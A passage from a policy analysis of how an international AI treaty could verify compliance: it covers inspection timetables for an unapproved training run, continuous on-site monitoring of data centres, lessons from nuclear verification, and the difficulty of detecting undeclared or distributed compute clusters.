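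All these timetables assume that A learns of the run on day 2. Continuous monitoring could provide a warning much sooner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires permanent on-site verification at declared facilities, using methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs.

The cluster in the test case would reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 42 minutes. If monitors recognised the unapproved run at that point, the Council could approve an inspection at once. If B then gave access within 24 hours, inspectors would enter on day 1, with the run at about a third of the limit. They would enter on day 1.3 under the INF timetable, and on day 6 under the chemical timetable, when the run would be at twice the limit. Monitoring therefore helps to prevent a breach only if the rules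 also give inspectors fast access.

The calculation also assumes that instruments can recognise a run within minutes across thousands of chips, but most published tests involved only one chip. Slower monitoring would still provide a valuable record. If a device had stored fingerprints of the data centre's traffic since day 0, a team arriving on day 153 could test whether the files B handed over were the originals. Without such a device, the team would have to rely on either B's account or A's.

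Monitoring also changes what happens if B refuses access. Under the draft, if the technical body can't be sufficiently sure that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off. B would no longer gain time by arguing about access, because its chips would have to stay idle during the argument. B could disobey, but infrared images would probably show that a site of this size was still running, and A would not need to prove what the chips were computing.

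Permanent monitoring has a track record in the nuclear field, but not for computation. According to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, the agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear facilities. American inspectors also watched the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk for two decades, but the Bush administration agreed to end the arrangement and Russia rebuffed American efforts to restore it under New START, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Russia instead promised 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. An AI agreement that relied on resident monitors could lose them in the same way at its first renegotiation.

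Cameras and sensors also don't help at a site the agency doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing an IAEA practice and checking data centres against their building plans for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. They also warn that inspections get harder as training across many smaller clusters becomes more successful. Suppose B divided the run among ten secret sites with 1,000 chips each. Finding one would prove that B had an illegal cluster, but establishing the size of the run could mean visiting all ten, half of the draft treaty's yearly quota of inspections.
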